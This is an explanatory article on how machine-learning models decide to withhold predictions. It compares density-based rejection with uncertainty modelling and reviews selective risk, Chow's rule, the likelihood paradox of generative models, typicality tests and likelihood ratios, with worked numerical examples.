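# Density-based rejection and uncertainty modelling for predictions where training data are sparse

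## When a model should decline to predict

Density-based rejection and uncertainty modelling are two ways of deciding when a machine-learning model should withhold its prediction. A standard model returns an answer for every input, including inputs that resemble nothing in its training data and inputs whose correct answer nobody could know in advance. A model with a reject option can withhold its prediction and pass the case to a person, a further test or a slower model. Density-based rejection withholds the prediction when there are few training data near the input. Uncertainty modelling estimates how unreliable the prediction is and withholds it when that estimate is high. The two methods often reject the same inputs, but where they differ, one lets through errors that the other would have stopped.

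The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides a model that can decline to predict into two parts. The predictor, h, maps an input x to a predicted target, which may be a class ("benign") or a number (a price). The rejector determines, for each input, whether the model outputs that prediction or withholds it.

Two quantities describe how well the pair works, and El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave them their standard form. Write g(x) = 1 if the model accepts the input and g(x) = 0 if it rejects. Coverage is the average of g over all inputs, so it is the share of inputs that get a prediction. Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs only:

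selective risk = E[loss(h(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and would misread 70 of them if it had to answer every time. With a rejector, it answers on 800 and misreads 24 of those. Its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 3%, down from 7%. The 200 rejected scans contain the other 46 errors, a rate of 23%, so they are a harder group. A model can always lower its selective risk by answering only the easiest cases, so neither number means much without the other.

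### Chow's rule

In papers published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow gave the classical rule for when a model should reject. Chow's rule assumes that the decision-maker knows the exact probability of each class given the input. It says to reject when the expected loss from predicting exceeds c, the fixed penalty for rejecting.

Under the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the best guess is the most probable class. If that class has probability p_max, the guess is wrong with probability 1 − p_max. The model should therefore reject when 1 − p_max > c, where c is the loss for rejecting, or equivalently when p_max < 1 − c.

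If the rejection cost c is 0.2 and an error has a loss of 1, the threshold is 0.8. An input with class probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.3 if the model predicts, which is more than 0.2, so the model should reject it. At 0.9 and 0.1 the expected loss is 0.1, so the model should predict. At exactly 0.8 the two options have the same expected loss. Above the threshold, the precise probability does not affect the decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same rejection cost to show that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. With two classes, rejecting never lowers the expected loss if c is 0.5 or more, because the more probable class always has a probability of at least 0.5.

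Chow's 1970 paper covered only the 0/1 loss, but the rule also applies to other losses. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, state it in terms of the conditional risk r(x), the expected loss of the prediction at the input x. In regression with squared error, the best prediction is the target's mean at x, and its expected loss is the target's variance at x. If rejecting incurs a loss of 9, the model should therefore reject wherever the target's standard deviation is above 3.

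Setting a penalty for rejection can be hard, because it means deciding, for example, how many missed tumours equal an hour of a radiologist's time. Alternatives are to cap the selective risk and maximise coverage, or to set a minimum coverage and minimise the selective risk. Franc and colleagues proved that all three formulations lead to the same strategy of accepting inputs in order of increasing r(x) up to a threshold, and that they differ only in where the threshold falls.

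All of this assumes that the probabilities are right, but a real model only estimates them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections once the estimates contain errors. These errors can be large. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) show two photographs that EfficientNet, an image classifier, mislabelled with certainties above the 0.8 threshold, calling one "typewriter keyboard" with 83.14% certainty and the other "stone wall" with 87.63%.

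### Ambiguity, novelty and the wrong kind of model

Hendrickx and colleagues sort rejections into two types, which are easiest to see as pictures.

In a classification problem with two input variables, the positive and negative examples might form two clouds on a scatter plot that overlap in a strip down the middle. Declining to predict in that strip is called ambiguity rejection. A new point there has plenty of training examples around it, but they are a mixture of both classes, and more examples would be mixed in the same way. Novelty rejection is declining to predict where there are no training examples, such as in a far corner of the plot. The predictor's boundary extends through that empty space, so the predictor still assigns a class to any point there, but no data support the assignment.

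The regression picture has one input on the horizontal axis and the target on the vertical. Over most of the range the points lie close to a curve, but over one stretch they scatter widely around it. Declining to predict in that stretch is called ambiguity rejection. The fitted curve continues beyond the last training point, where the true relation may bend away from it. Declining to predict there is called novelty rejection.

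Predictions may also be wrong because the chosen class of models cannot represent the true relation, as when a straight boundary is used where the true one is curved, or a quadratic is fitted to something that is not quadratic. The model will then be wrong in the same places every time, even if the training data are dense and the target is free of noise. The survey puts this under ambiguity rejection because more data does not correct it. A more flexible model might, but it would need more training data and would overfit more easily. This kind of error is hard for rejectors in general to detect, because the density of the inputs gives no warning of it and the predictor's own confidence comes from the same unsuitable model.

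### The two distributions

Behind these pictures are two separate mathematical objects. The joint distribution of inputs and targets factors as

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

The input density p(x) describes how concentrated the training distribution is around x, regardless of the target. The conditional distribution p(y|x) describes which targets occur at x and how often. Neither determines the other. In the regression picture, for example, moving points up or down changes p(y|x) but not p(x).

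Chow's rule uses only p(y|x). Someone who knew the true p(y|x) would have no reason to reject an input for being rare. Even if only one input in a million looks like this one, they should predict if its top class has probability 0.99 and rejecting carries a loss of 0.2. Franc and colleagues use the density only to set the threshold for a given coverage or risk, because that requires knowing how many inputs fall on each side. The density doesn't affect which of two inputs is riskier.

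The case for using density therefore has to rest on estimation. A learner must estimate p(y|x) from examples, and it has few examples where p(x) is low. The dispute between the two approaches is about how well p(x) indicates the resulting error and how much other error it leaves out.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The usual names for the two sources of uncertainty are aleatoric, from the Latin for dice, and epistemic, from the Greek for knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain them with a pair of questions. Will this coin land heads or tails? Does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? A person may be at fifty-fifty on both. Nothing the person could practically learn will settle the coin toss, whereas a dictionary settles the other question at once. (It means head.)

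Aleatoric uncertainty is the part of the expected error that remains even when the true relation between input and target is known. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that comes from limited knowledge, which more data could reduce. A forecast can have much of one and little of the other. In an example that Hüllermeier and Waegeman take from earlier work, a forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from so little data that the estimate itself is doubtful.

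Ambiguity and novelty only partly match aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The overlapping clouds are both ambiguous and aleatoric, and the points in the empty corner are both novel and epistemic. But Hendrickx and colleagues count a straight boundary fitted to a curved one as ambiguity, while Hüllermeier and Waegeman count it as epistemic uncertainty, because the error comes from ignorance of the right model and not from chance. Whether the uncertainty in the overlap is irreducible also depends on which features are measured. An additional feature may separate the two clouds in the larger space and remove that uncertainty.

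Epistemic uncertainty can be a reason to reject even when there is no aleatoric uncertainty. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied this case, assuming that every input has one correct label and that some rule in a known, finite set of candidates gets all of them right. If the probabilities were known, Chow's rule would never reject, since the top class would always have probability 1. But when a learner has only a finite sample, several candidate rules may fit it equally well. If the learner rejects every input to which those rules give different labels, its accepted predictions are never wrong, and the share it must reject shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the sample size.

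Researchers do not agree on how to define epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the aleatoric–epistemic distinction, describes competing definitions based on disagreement among plausible models, the number of such models, or how well the training data support a prediction. The last is closest to the idea behind density-based rejection.

### Sparse regions and foreign inputs

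Whether more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty depends on which inputs the data cover. Young (2026) shows this with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. The input can only be 0 or 1. All training examples have input 0, and their labels are fair coin flips. At input 1, the label equals a hidden bit that has no influence on anything at input 0. The learner's uncertainty about the label at input 1 is entirely epistemic, but a million more examples at input 0 would not reduce it, while a single example at input 1 would eliminate it.

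Young then lets a small fraction η of the training examples fall at input 1, with some noise in the labels there. More data now helps, but the number of examples needed grows as 1/η. If one draw in a million lands in a region, a training set of 10,000 contains on average 0.01 examples from it, so for a learner with that much data, the region is effectively outside the training distribution.

That is why one term, low-data region, is useful for both situations, though they differ. A sparse region inside the training distribution fills up, however slowly, as the sample grows. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, places many of its "hard samples" in such regions, including blurred or partly hidden objects and members of rare classes. It notes that a larger sample often helps with them. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, by contrast, comes from a different distribution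 than the training data. For a classifier trained on cats and dogs, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists foxes, ducks, houses, and cat and dog breeds missing from the training set as examples. It separates far OOD inputs, which are easy to detect, from near OOD inputs, which lie close to the training data and are easy to confuse with it.

Whether an input is OOD therefore depends on where it came from, not on the density of the region where it lies. A rare breed in the training set lies in a sparse region but is not OOD, and a near-OOD input can lie in a fairly dense region. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise popular detectors for equating being OOD with high uncertainty or with a large distance from the training data in the network's internal features.

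Whether a rejector should treat rare inputs differently from unseen ones depends on its purpose. If the aim is to avoid errors, it may make sense to reject both a rare breed and an unseen one. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) accordingly groups inherently rare inputs and distribution shifts under novelty rejection. If the aim is to detect a failed camera or a change in the patient population, rejecting rare but legitimate inputs is a false alarm.

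### Before the predictor or after it

Rejectors can also be placed in different positions relative to the predictor. In what Hendrickx and colleagues call a separated architecture, the rejector filters inputs before they reach the predictor. It compares each input with the training data, for instance by estimating the data's density, and either passes the input on or rejects it. Such a filter works with any predictor, including one already in use, and avoids running the predictor on rejected inputs. But it has no access to the predictor's behaviour, so in practice people use it almost only for novelty rejection. One exception described in their survey is a separate rejector network that was penalised during training for the predictor's mistakes, so that it could later recognise similar inputs on its own.

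A dependent rejector acts after the predictor and uses its output. The simplest version applies Chow's threshold to the predictor's top class probability. This makes ambiguity rejection possible, but its quality depends on the quality of that confidence score, which can be badly misleading for novel inputs. For example, suppose a logistic regression with one input gives the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and all its training inputs lie between −3 and 3. At x = 3 the probability is about 0.95. At x = 30, far outside the training range, it differs from 1 by less than one part in a trillion, so the threshold accepts the input even though the model has no training data near it.

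The survey also describes an integrated architecture, in which a single model learns to predict and reject at the same time, with rejection as an additional output. Prediction and rejection can then adapt to each other during training, but this requires a purpose-built learning algorithm.

### Measuring a rejector

Comparisons of rejectors mostly use one of two measures, and they answer different questions.

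The risk-coverage curve shows how selective risk changes as the model accepts more inputs. To draw it, one sorts the test predictions from most to least confident and computes the error rate among those accepted so far. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) does this for cervical smears, keeping the most confident fraction and deferring the rest. With five predictions, two of them wrong, the calculation looks like this:

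| Confidence | Correct? | Coverage down to this row | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 20% | 0 |
| 0.95 | yes | 40% | 0 |
| 0.90 | no | 60% | 1/3 |
| 0.70 | yes | 80% | 1/4 |
| 0.60 | no | 100% | 2/5 |

The confident error in the third row raises the curve. If both errors had come last, the risk would have stayed at zero up to 60% coverage. Researchers summarize the curve by the area under it, which is roughly the average risk over all coverage levels. Lower is better, and the area here is about 0.20, compared with 0.13 for the ideal order. "AURC" usually means this area, but Hendrickx and colleagues use it for the area under a curve of accuracy against rejection rate, where higher is better.

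A single point on the risk-coverage curve is often more informative than the area under it. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) let the user set a tolerable risk, and a trained network rejected as many inputs as needed to meet it. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that they reached 2% error at 60% coverage on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, counting an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's top five guesses.

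The curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Rabanser (2025) concludes in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on selective prediction, that recalibrating a model's probabilities without changing their order can make Chow's threshold more accurate but cannot fix a bad ranking.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure for OOD detection. It is the probability that a score ranks a random OOD input above a random in-distribution one. Suppose a novelty score gives two OOD inputs 0.9 and 0.4, and three in-distribution inputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The OOD input at 0.9 outranks all three in-distribution inputs and the one at 0.4 outranks two, so the OOD input ranks higher in five of the six pairs and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means perfect separation.

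That calculation doesn't use the predictor or the correct answers. A score could separate the OOD inputs perfectly and still accept every point in the strip where the two clouds overlap. On a test set without OOD inputs, its risk-coverage curve might then be no better than that of random rejection.

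## Rejecting by the density of the training inputs

A density-based rejector needs the training inputs but not their labels. Practitioners first fit an estimator that gives an input a high score where training inputs are concentrated and a low score where they are sparse. They then score held-out inputs from the same source and set the threshold at a low quantile of those scores, such as the 5% quantile. The rejector withholds the prediction for any new input that scores below the threshold.

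### Five ways to score an input

Kernel density estimation puts a small bump on every training input and averages the bumps. For n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ in d dimensions, the estimate is

p̂(x) = (1 / (n · h^d)) · Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

where K is the shape of the bump, usually a standard Gaussian, and the bandwidth h is its width. Suppose the training inputs are 1, 2, 2.5 and 6, and h = 1. At x = 2, where three bumps overlap, the estimate is about 0.25. At x = 4.5, in the gap, it is about 0.05. The method assumes little about the shape of the distribution, but a very small h leaves a spike on each training input and a very large one fills in the gaps. The number of training inputs it needs also grows very fast with d.

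A Gaussian mixture assumes that the inputs come from a limited number of bell-shaped clusters:

p̂(x) = Σₘ πₘ · N(x; μₘ, Σₘ)

Here πₘ is the share of inputs in cluster m, μₘ is its centre and Σₘ is its covariance, which describes its spread and orientation. Fitting means finding the values that make the training inputs most probable. Fitting takes far less data than kernel density estimation if the assumption is roughly right, but a wrong assumption can give a high density where there are no data. For example, a single Gaussian fitted to a ring of points peaks in the empty middle.

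An even simpler rejector uses r_k(x), the distance from x to its k-th nearest training input, and rejects x if this distance is too large. The distance also gives a density estimate of k / (n · V · r_k^d), since k points lie within a ball of radius r_k, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1.

The local outlier factor compares an input's distance to its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own nearest neighbours. Suppose the training inputs form a tight group at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and a loose one at 10, 12, 14 and 16. A new input at 1.3 is 1 away from its nearest neighbour and one at 18 is 2 away, so by distance alone 18 looks more novel. But the spacing is 0.1 in the tight group and 2 in the loose one. With k = 1, the local outlier factor is therefore 10 for the input at 1.3 and 1 for the input at 18, where 1 means that an input is as isolated as its neighbours.

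An isolation forest detects unusual inputs without estimating a density. It consists of many random trees, each grown on a small random sample of the training inputs. At every node, the algorithm picks a variable at random, then a random split value between that variable's smallest and largest values in the node. It keeps splitting until each training input is alone in its node or the tree reaches a depth limit. An input in a sparse area is isolated after a few splits, while one in a dense area needs many, so a short average path across the trees marks an unusual input.

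Hendrickx and colleagues warn that an outlier detector used as a rejector must extrapolate. Its outlier score has to be higher outside the training data than for any training example. Otherwise, every threshold either rejects nothing or also rejects training data. With one input variable, an isolation forest fails this requirement. Its splits all lie within the range of the training data, so if the largest training input is 3, an input of 1,000 follows the same path through every tree as an input of 3. By contrast, neighbour distances keep growing as an input moves away from the training data, and a Gaussian kernel estimate keeps falling.

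### Setting the threshold

The threshold has to come from held-out inputs because an estimator tends to give its own training data higher density scores than new data. In kernel density estimation, each training input raises the estimated density at its own location, and in a neighbour search it can be its own nearest neighbour at distance zero. A threshold at the 5% quantile of training scores would therefore reject more than 5% of new inputs from the same distribution. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the threshold is roughly the 50th lowest score, and coverage on further inputs from the same distribution is then close to 95%. The quantile controls only this coverage, not how many OOD inputs the rejector will catch or how often the predictor will be wrong on the inputs it accepts.

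If the training data come from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the least dense 5% of inputs are the 2.5% in each tail, because the density is symmetric and falls with distance from 0. The rejector therefore rejects every input below −1.96 or above 1.96, where the density is less than about 0.058. It accepts an input of 1.5, which has density 0.130, and rejects an input of 2.5, which has density 0.018.

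### The argument for rejecting at low density

The usual case for the method appears in the introduction to a paper that goes on to attack it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace the idea to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. It comes down to three premises:

1. Where the input density is low, few training inputs lie nearby.
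2. Where few training inputs lie nearby, the model has too little evidence for a reliable prediction.
3. A model should withhold unreliable predictions.

Chow's rule, stated informally, is to withhold unreliable predictions. Whether a shortage of nearby training data makes a prediction unreliable depends on the predictor and on how the target behaves. Critics have mostly questioned the link between density and the amount of nearby data, although it seems almost true by definition.

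Rejecting by density requires the density to be low where training data are sparse, and only there. The rejector will discard good predictions if an input can have low density with plenty of training data around it, and will accept inputs it was meant to reject if an input can have high density with no training data around it.

A quantile threshold can reject inputs in regions with plenty of data, because it measures only relative rarity, and even a sparse region fills up as the data set grows. One expects 0.35 of 100 training inputs from N(0, 1) to fall between 2.4 and 2.6, but about 3,500 of a million. The 5% threshold rejects an input of 2.5 in both cases, although a model might have learned that region perfectly well from the larger data set. To reject for lack of data, one should therefore count the neighbours within a fixed distance, or at least lower the quantile as the data set grows.

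### High density without nearby data

The opposite failure occurs only in many dimensions. A standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, where every coordinate is an independent draw from N(0, 1), has its highest density at the centre, and the density falls as exp(−r²/2) with the distance r. At r = 10 it is lower than at the centre by a factor of e^50, about 5 × 10²¹. But about 95% of samples lie between 8.6 and 11.4 from the centre, and the chance that a sample falls within 5 of it is around one in 10¹⁵.

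Few samples fall near the centre because a thin shell at radius r has a volume proportional to r^99, so even a very high density there adds up to almost no probability. A rejector that drops the least dense 5% rejects inputs beyond a radius of about 11.2 and gives the centre the best score. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, caution against confusing a lack of samples with a low density.

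The same thing happens with images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, describe a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey image. That image is the Gaussian's densest point, but no sample from it looks grey. They also mention a model of clothing photographs that gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, though the model never generated one.

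Using distances to neighbours doesn't fix this, because the centre of the 100-dimensional Gaussian is closer to the training samples than they are to one another. The centre is only about 10 from each sample, while two samples are typically about √200, or 14, apart. The harm from accepting the centre depends on the predictor. A linear regression is most precise at the average of its training inputs, so accepting the centre would be correct. But if an image classifier accepts a blank grey picture, no label it gives will be correct.

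### Foreign data in the middle of the training data

A simpler problem arises in one dimension. Zhang and Wischik consider a model that has learned N(0, 1) perfectly and then receives OOD data from a much narrower distribution around the same mean. Let the narrow one be N(0, 0.01), with variance 0.01. The log density of x under N(0, 1) is

log p(x) = −½ log(2π) − x²/2 = −0.919 − x²/2

The average of x² is 1 for the training distribution and 0.01 for the narrow one, so the average log density is −1.419 for in-distribution data and −0.924 for OOD data. (Zhang and Wischik print the constant with the wrong sign, which does not change the comparison.) The OOD data score higher even though the density is known exactly. Using low density to detect OOD data gives an AUROC of about 0.06 here, far worse than guessing.

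High density still indicates nearby training data in this example. The narrow data lie where training inputs are densest, so the predictor should do well on them if the target depends on x in the same way as before. Accepting them is a mistake only if the rejector is meant to detect a change of source. Zhang and Wischik similarly call density entirely reasonable for finding outliers, meaning points that are unusual for the training distribution, but unsuitable for telling two distributions apart.

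The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that directions in which the training data hardly vary can dominate the likelihood. An out-of-distribution input that is near the middle of the training data in those directions may then receive a higher likelihood than ordinary data.

### Changing the coordinates

Density also depends on how one writes the input down. If z = f(x) is an invertible change of coordinates, the density in the new coordinates is

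p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

In several dimensions, the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which f locally stretches volume, replaces f′(x). The density falls where the new coordinates spread points apart and rises where they squeeze points together.

This can reverse a rejector's decisions. Suppose the input is the concentration of some substance, and its logarithm follows N(0, 1). A chemist who records the logarithm and rejects the least dense 5% rejects concentrations below 0.14 and above 7.1. A colleague who records the same samples as plain concentrations and applies the same rule rejects those below roughly 0.03 and above roughly 5.2. The first chemist therefore rejects a sample at 0.1 and accepts one at 6, while the second does the opposite, even though both have the exact density and the same information.

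Le Lan and Dinh (2021) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a change of coordinates can remove or reorder the differences in density that rejection relies on. In one dimension, replacing each x by the share of the distribution that lies below it gives a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Every input then has density 1, so no density threshold can separate them. The same construction works in any number of dimensions under weak conditions. They also prove that for practically any ranking of the inputs, there is a continuous invertible change of coordinates in which the densities follow that ranking. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

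Le Lan and Dinh conclude that an anomaly detector with unlimited data should give the same answer in any coordinates, as a perfect classifier would, and that density methods violate this principle. They argue that this matters even if nobody scrambles inputs to defeat a detector, because input formats are seldom designed with outliers in mind. Camera tuning, image processing and downsampling all affect the pixel values that a density model receives.

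In one of their examples, nearly all pixels are shades of black and about one in a thousand is pure white. A person would see the white pixels as the anomalies. But the black pixels are spread over a thousand times more volume in colour space, so the two densities are equal. The rule instead flags a rare dark grey that hardly anyone would notice.

The more convincing defence is that the choice of coordinates can reflect knowledge of the problem. An engineer who monitors a pump by temperature and pressure may have chosen those variables, and their scales, because equal steps affect the pump's behaviour about equally. A point far from past readings on those scales is then unusual in a sense the engineer cares about, and the possibility of re-expressing pressure in a strange unit doesn't change that. Density is therefore a sound way to find outliers in fixed, meaningful coordinates like these.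 This defence doesn't apply to raw pixels, because equal changes in pixel values can be invisible in one image and alter the subject of another.

### House numbers and photographs

The problem became famous through a 2018 paper in which Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and another dataset, SVHN, contains photographs of house numbers at the same size. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns an image into Gaussian noise, so the change-of-variables formula gives the exact density of any image under the model.

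They reported densities in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's density, divided by its number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and SVHN images averaged 2.389. Over the 3,072 pixel values of an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical SVHN house number a density about 2^3300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, even though it was trained on CIFAR-10. Similarly, a flow trained on pictures of clothing assigned higher densities to handwritten digits, which averaged 1.833 bits per dimension, than to clothing, which averaged 2.958.

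Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, behaved the same way. But a flow trained on SVHN did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10. For a classifier of animals and vehicles, the high density assigned to SVHN matters more than the narrow Gaussian did, because every house number the classifier accepts is an error.

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the volume term in the change-of-variables formula caused the problem, but flows with a constant volume term had it too. Their explanation was that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with a similar mean and a smaller variance, as in the one-dimensional example, but in 3,072 dimensions.

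Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a decomposition from earlier work that shows when this happens. Write P for the in-distribution data, Q for the OOD data and M for the model. Then

average log density of P − average log density of Q = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly M describes a distribution, and H, the entropy, measures how spread out a distribution is. A good detector needs the left side to be positive. For a well-fitted model, KL(P‖M) is close to zero and KL(Q‖M) is large, which raises the left side. But if the OOD data are much less spread out than the training data, H(Q) − H(P) is negative and can outweigh the difference between the KL terms. In the example with N(0, 1) and N(0, 0.01), the terms are 1.81 − 0 − 2.30, or about −0.495, which matches the gap between the two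 averages above.

To test this, Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to the SVHN images, which raises their entropy, and left the flow unchanged. The AUROC rose steadily and came close to 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. A real detector can't add noise only to the OOD inputs, so they added more noise to inputs that were less similar to the training images in the features of a separate pretrained network. This method worked about as well when the flow received only the noise. That is strong evidence that entropy drives these likelihoods, but it also suggests that the pretrained network's similarity score, rather than the flow, was detecting the OOD inputs.

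The problem persists in newer models. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) used CIFAR-10 and a modern method, flow matching, to train a continuous flow, which gradually transforms noise into images. The AUROC for detecting SVHN images from its likelihoods was 0.105. For corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC was 1.00 with added Gaussian noise, but 0.20 with Gaussian blur and 0.19 with changed contrast. Noise makes an image more complex and blur makes it simpler, so the likelihood was responding mostly to complexity.

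*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) replicated the effect outside images, on recordings of electrical brain activity. A resampling step that smoothed the signals raised their likelihood above that of the original recordings, and the most heavily distorted signals had the highest likelihood. A broken or badly configured device could produce similar smoothing, and a density-based rejector would accept the resulting signals. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) attributes the poor performance of deep generative models relative to dedicated discriminative detectors to this likelihood paradox.

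### Typicality tests

If samples almost never have the highest density, one remedy is to reject inputs whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. This is the typicality test that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019. For a single input the test statistic is

|−log p(x) − H|

where H is the model's entropy, which they estimate as the average of −log p over the training data. An input whose negative log density is far from that average is atypical. To set the threshold they repeatedly resample held-out data and take a high quantile of the resulting statistics. The test also works on batches of inputs, with the average of −log p over the batch in place of the single value, and it becomes more sensitive as the batch grows.

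For the 100-dimensional Gaussian, the statistic is ½|100 − r²|. It is 50 at the centre and above 20 for fewer than one sample in a hundred, so the test easily rejects the centre. In one dimension, the typicality test rejects the same inputs as a density threshold. For N(0, 1), the statistic is only 0.5 at 0, so the 5% test accepts the centre and rejects exactly the inputs more than 1.96 from it.

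Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect OOD data whose typical set lies inside that of the model. In practice this means data with ordinary likelihoods. Bomatter and colleagues found this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Their table of AUROC values compares likelihood, typicality and a test of their own:

| Training images | OOD images | Likelihood | Typicality | Noise test |
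|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

Typicality improves on likelihood in the two cases where likelihood fails badly, but does slightly worse in the other three. It also flags genuine CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds as the most suspicious, because their likelihoods are unusually high.

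The noise test runs the flow backwards, from image to noise, and checks whether the 3,072 resulting numbers look like independent draws from N(0, 1). It does not use the density. One statistic compares the numbers' distribution with the normal curve, and another looks for regular patterns among them. Held-out in-distribution images set the threshold, which controls the false alarm rate even if the flow is imperfect. One weakness is that large plain backgrounds leave visible patches in the noise, including for ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The test also scores only 0.671 on portraits when the model was trained on animals and vehicles, which is too low to be reliable.

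Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection, arguing that what counts as typical depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian, the centre is atypical in its distance from the origin, which is zero, but typical in the average of its coordinates, which is also zero. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 has a typical distance of 10, but its average is ten standard deviations from the mean. The usual definition settles the choice by measuring log density, but log density depends on the coordinate system. Le Lan and Dinh show that their constructions defeat typicality tests too, since every input is typical when every density equals 1.

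### Likelihood ratios and the choice of a stand-in

Zhang and Wischik think the trouble lies in using one distribution to answer a question about two. If the task is to decide whether an input came from p_in or from p_out, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, says that the best score is the likelihood ratio

p_out(x) / p_in(x)

No other score detects more OOD inputs than the ratio at any given false-alarm rate, so the ratio also has the highest possible AUROC. For N(0, 1) against N(0, 0.01), the ratio exceeds 1 when x is within about 0.22 of zero, and it raises the AUROC from 0.06 to 0.94. The ratio also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

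Since p_out is unknown, a detector needs a stand-in for it. Bishop's 1994 threshold uses one. If the stand-in is constant, ranking inputs by its ratio to p_in(x) is the same as ranking them by low density. Rejecting by density is therefore a likelihood-ratio test that assumes OOD inputs are spread evenly over the input space. This assumption also explains the dependence on coordinates, because a distribution that is even over concentrations is not even over their logarithms.

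Zhang and Wischik show that several apparent repairs of density-based detection amount to better stand-ins for the OOD distribution. One uses a model trained on a large, general collection of images. Another uses a model of training images perturbed to destroy the subject but keep the background. A third uses a compression program, treating an image that compresses to L bits as having a probability proportional to 2^(−L). The score becomes log₂ p_in(x) + L(x), which removes the advantage plain images would otherwise have. A fourth uses a model that processes only small patches, on the assumption that all photographs share their fine texture. In each case, dividing by the stand-in's density cancels what the OOD images have in common with the training images, so the ratio reflects how they differ.

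A stand-in is a guess about future inputs. Le Lan and Dinh cite a proof that no test can beat chance if the outlier distribution could be anything, so every detector makes such a guess. They favour ratios because a ratio makes the guess explicit.

In the example of the two Gaussians, rejection above a ratio of 1 would also exclude 17% of the ordinary inputs. These all come from the region with the most training data, where the predictor may well be most accurate. The optimal rule for handling both foreign inputs and unreliable predictions therefore adds a likelihood ratio to class confidence.

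### Whether better density models detect better

In 2025, Li and colleagues found that detection mostly did not improve as density models improved, which is evidence against poor estimation as the cause of poor detection. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, with one cluster for each ImageNet class, to the internal features that a trained network computes from the images. They then deliberately worsened the fit by moving the clusters' covariance step by step towards the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. At each step, the model described in-distribution data worse but detected OOD images better.

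Their results for flows are less consistent. They trained RealNVP flows of different sizes on the CelebA portraits and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the worst fit detected these images poorly. A better fit sometimes helped, but detection did not improve consistently and eventually declined as the fit kept improving. They also tested a diffusion transformer, a more recent type of image generator, using its denoising loss as the score. It detected photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist fairly well but failed badly on pictures of textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately despite never having trained on them.

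An example with one variable helps explain the mixture result. Let the in-distribution data come from N(0, 1) and the OOD data from N(2, 1), and let the model be N(μ, 1). The best fit is μ = 0, and low density under that model has an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving μ far to the left ruins the fit, but larger inputs then get lower density, and the AUROC rises to 0.92, the best that any score can achieve. Choosing this shift requires knowing that the OOD data lie on the right. If they lay on the left, the same shift would make detection much worse. The example shows that a better fit does not always improve detection, but it does not show how to choose a worse-fitting model that detects better.

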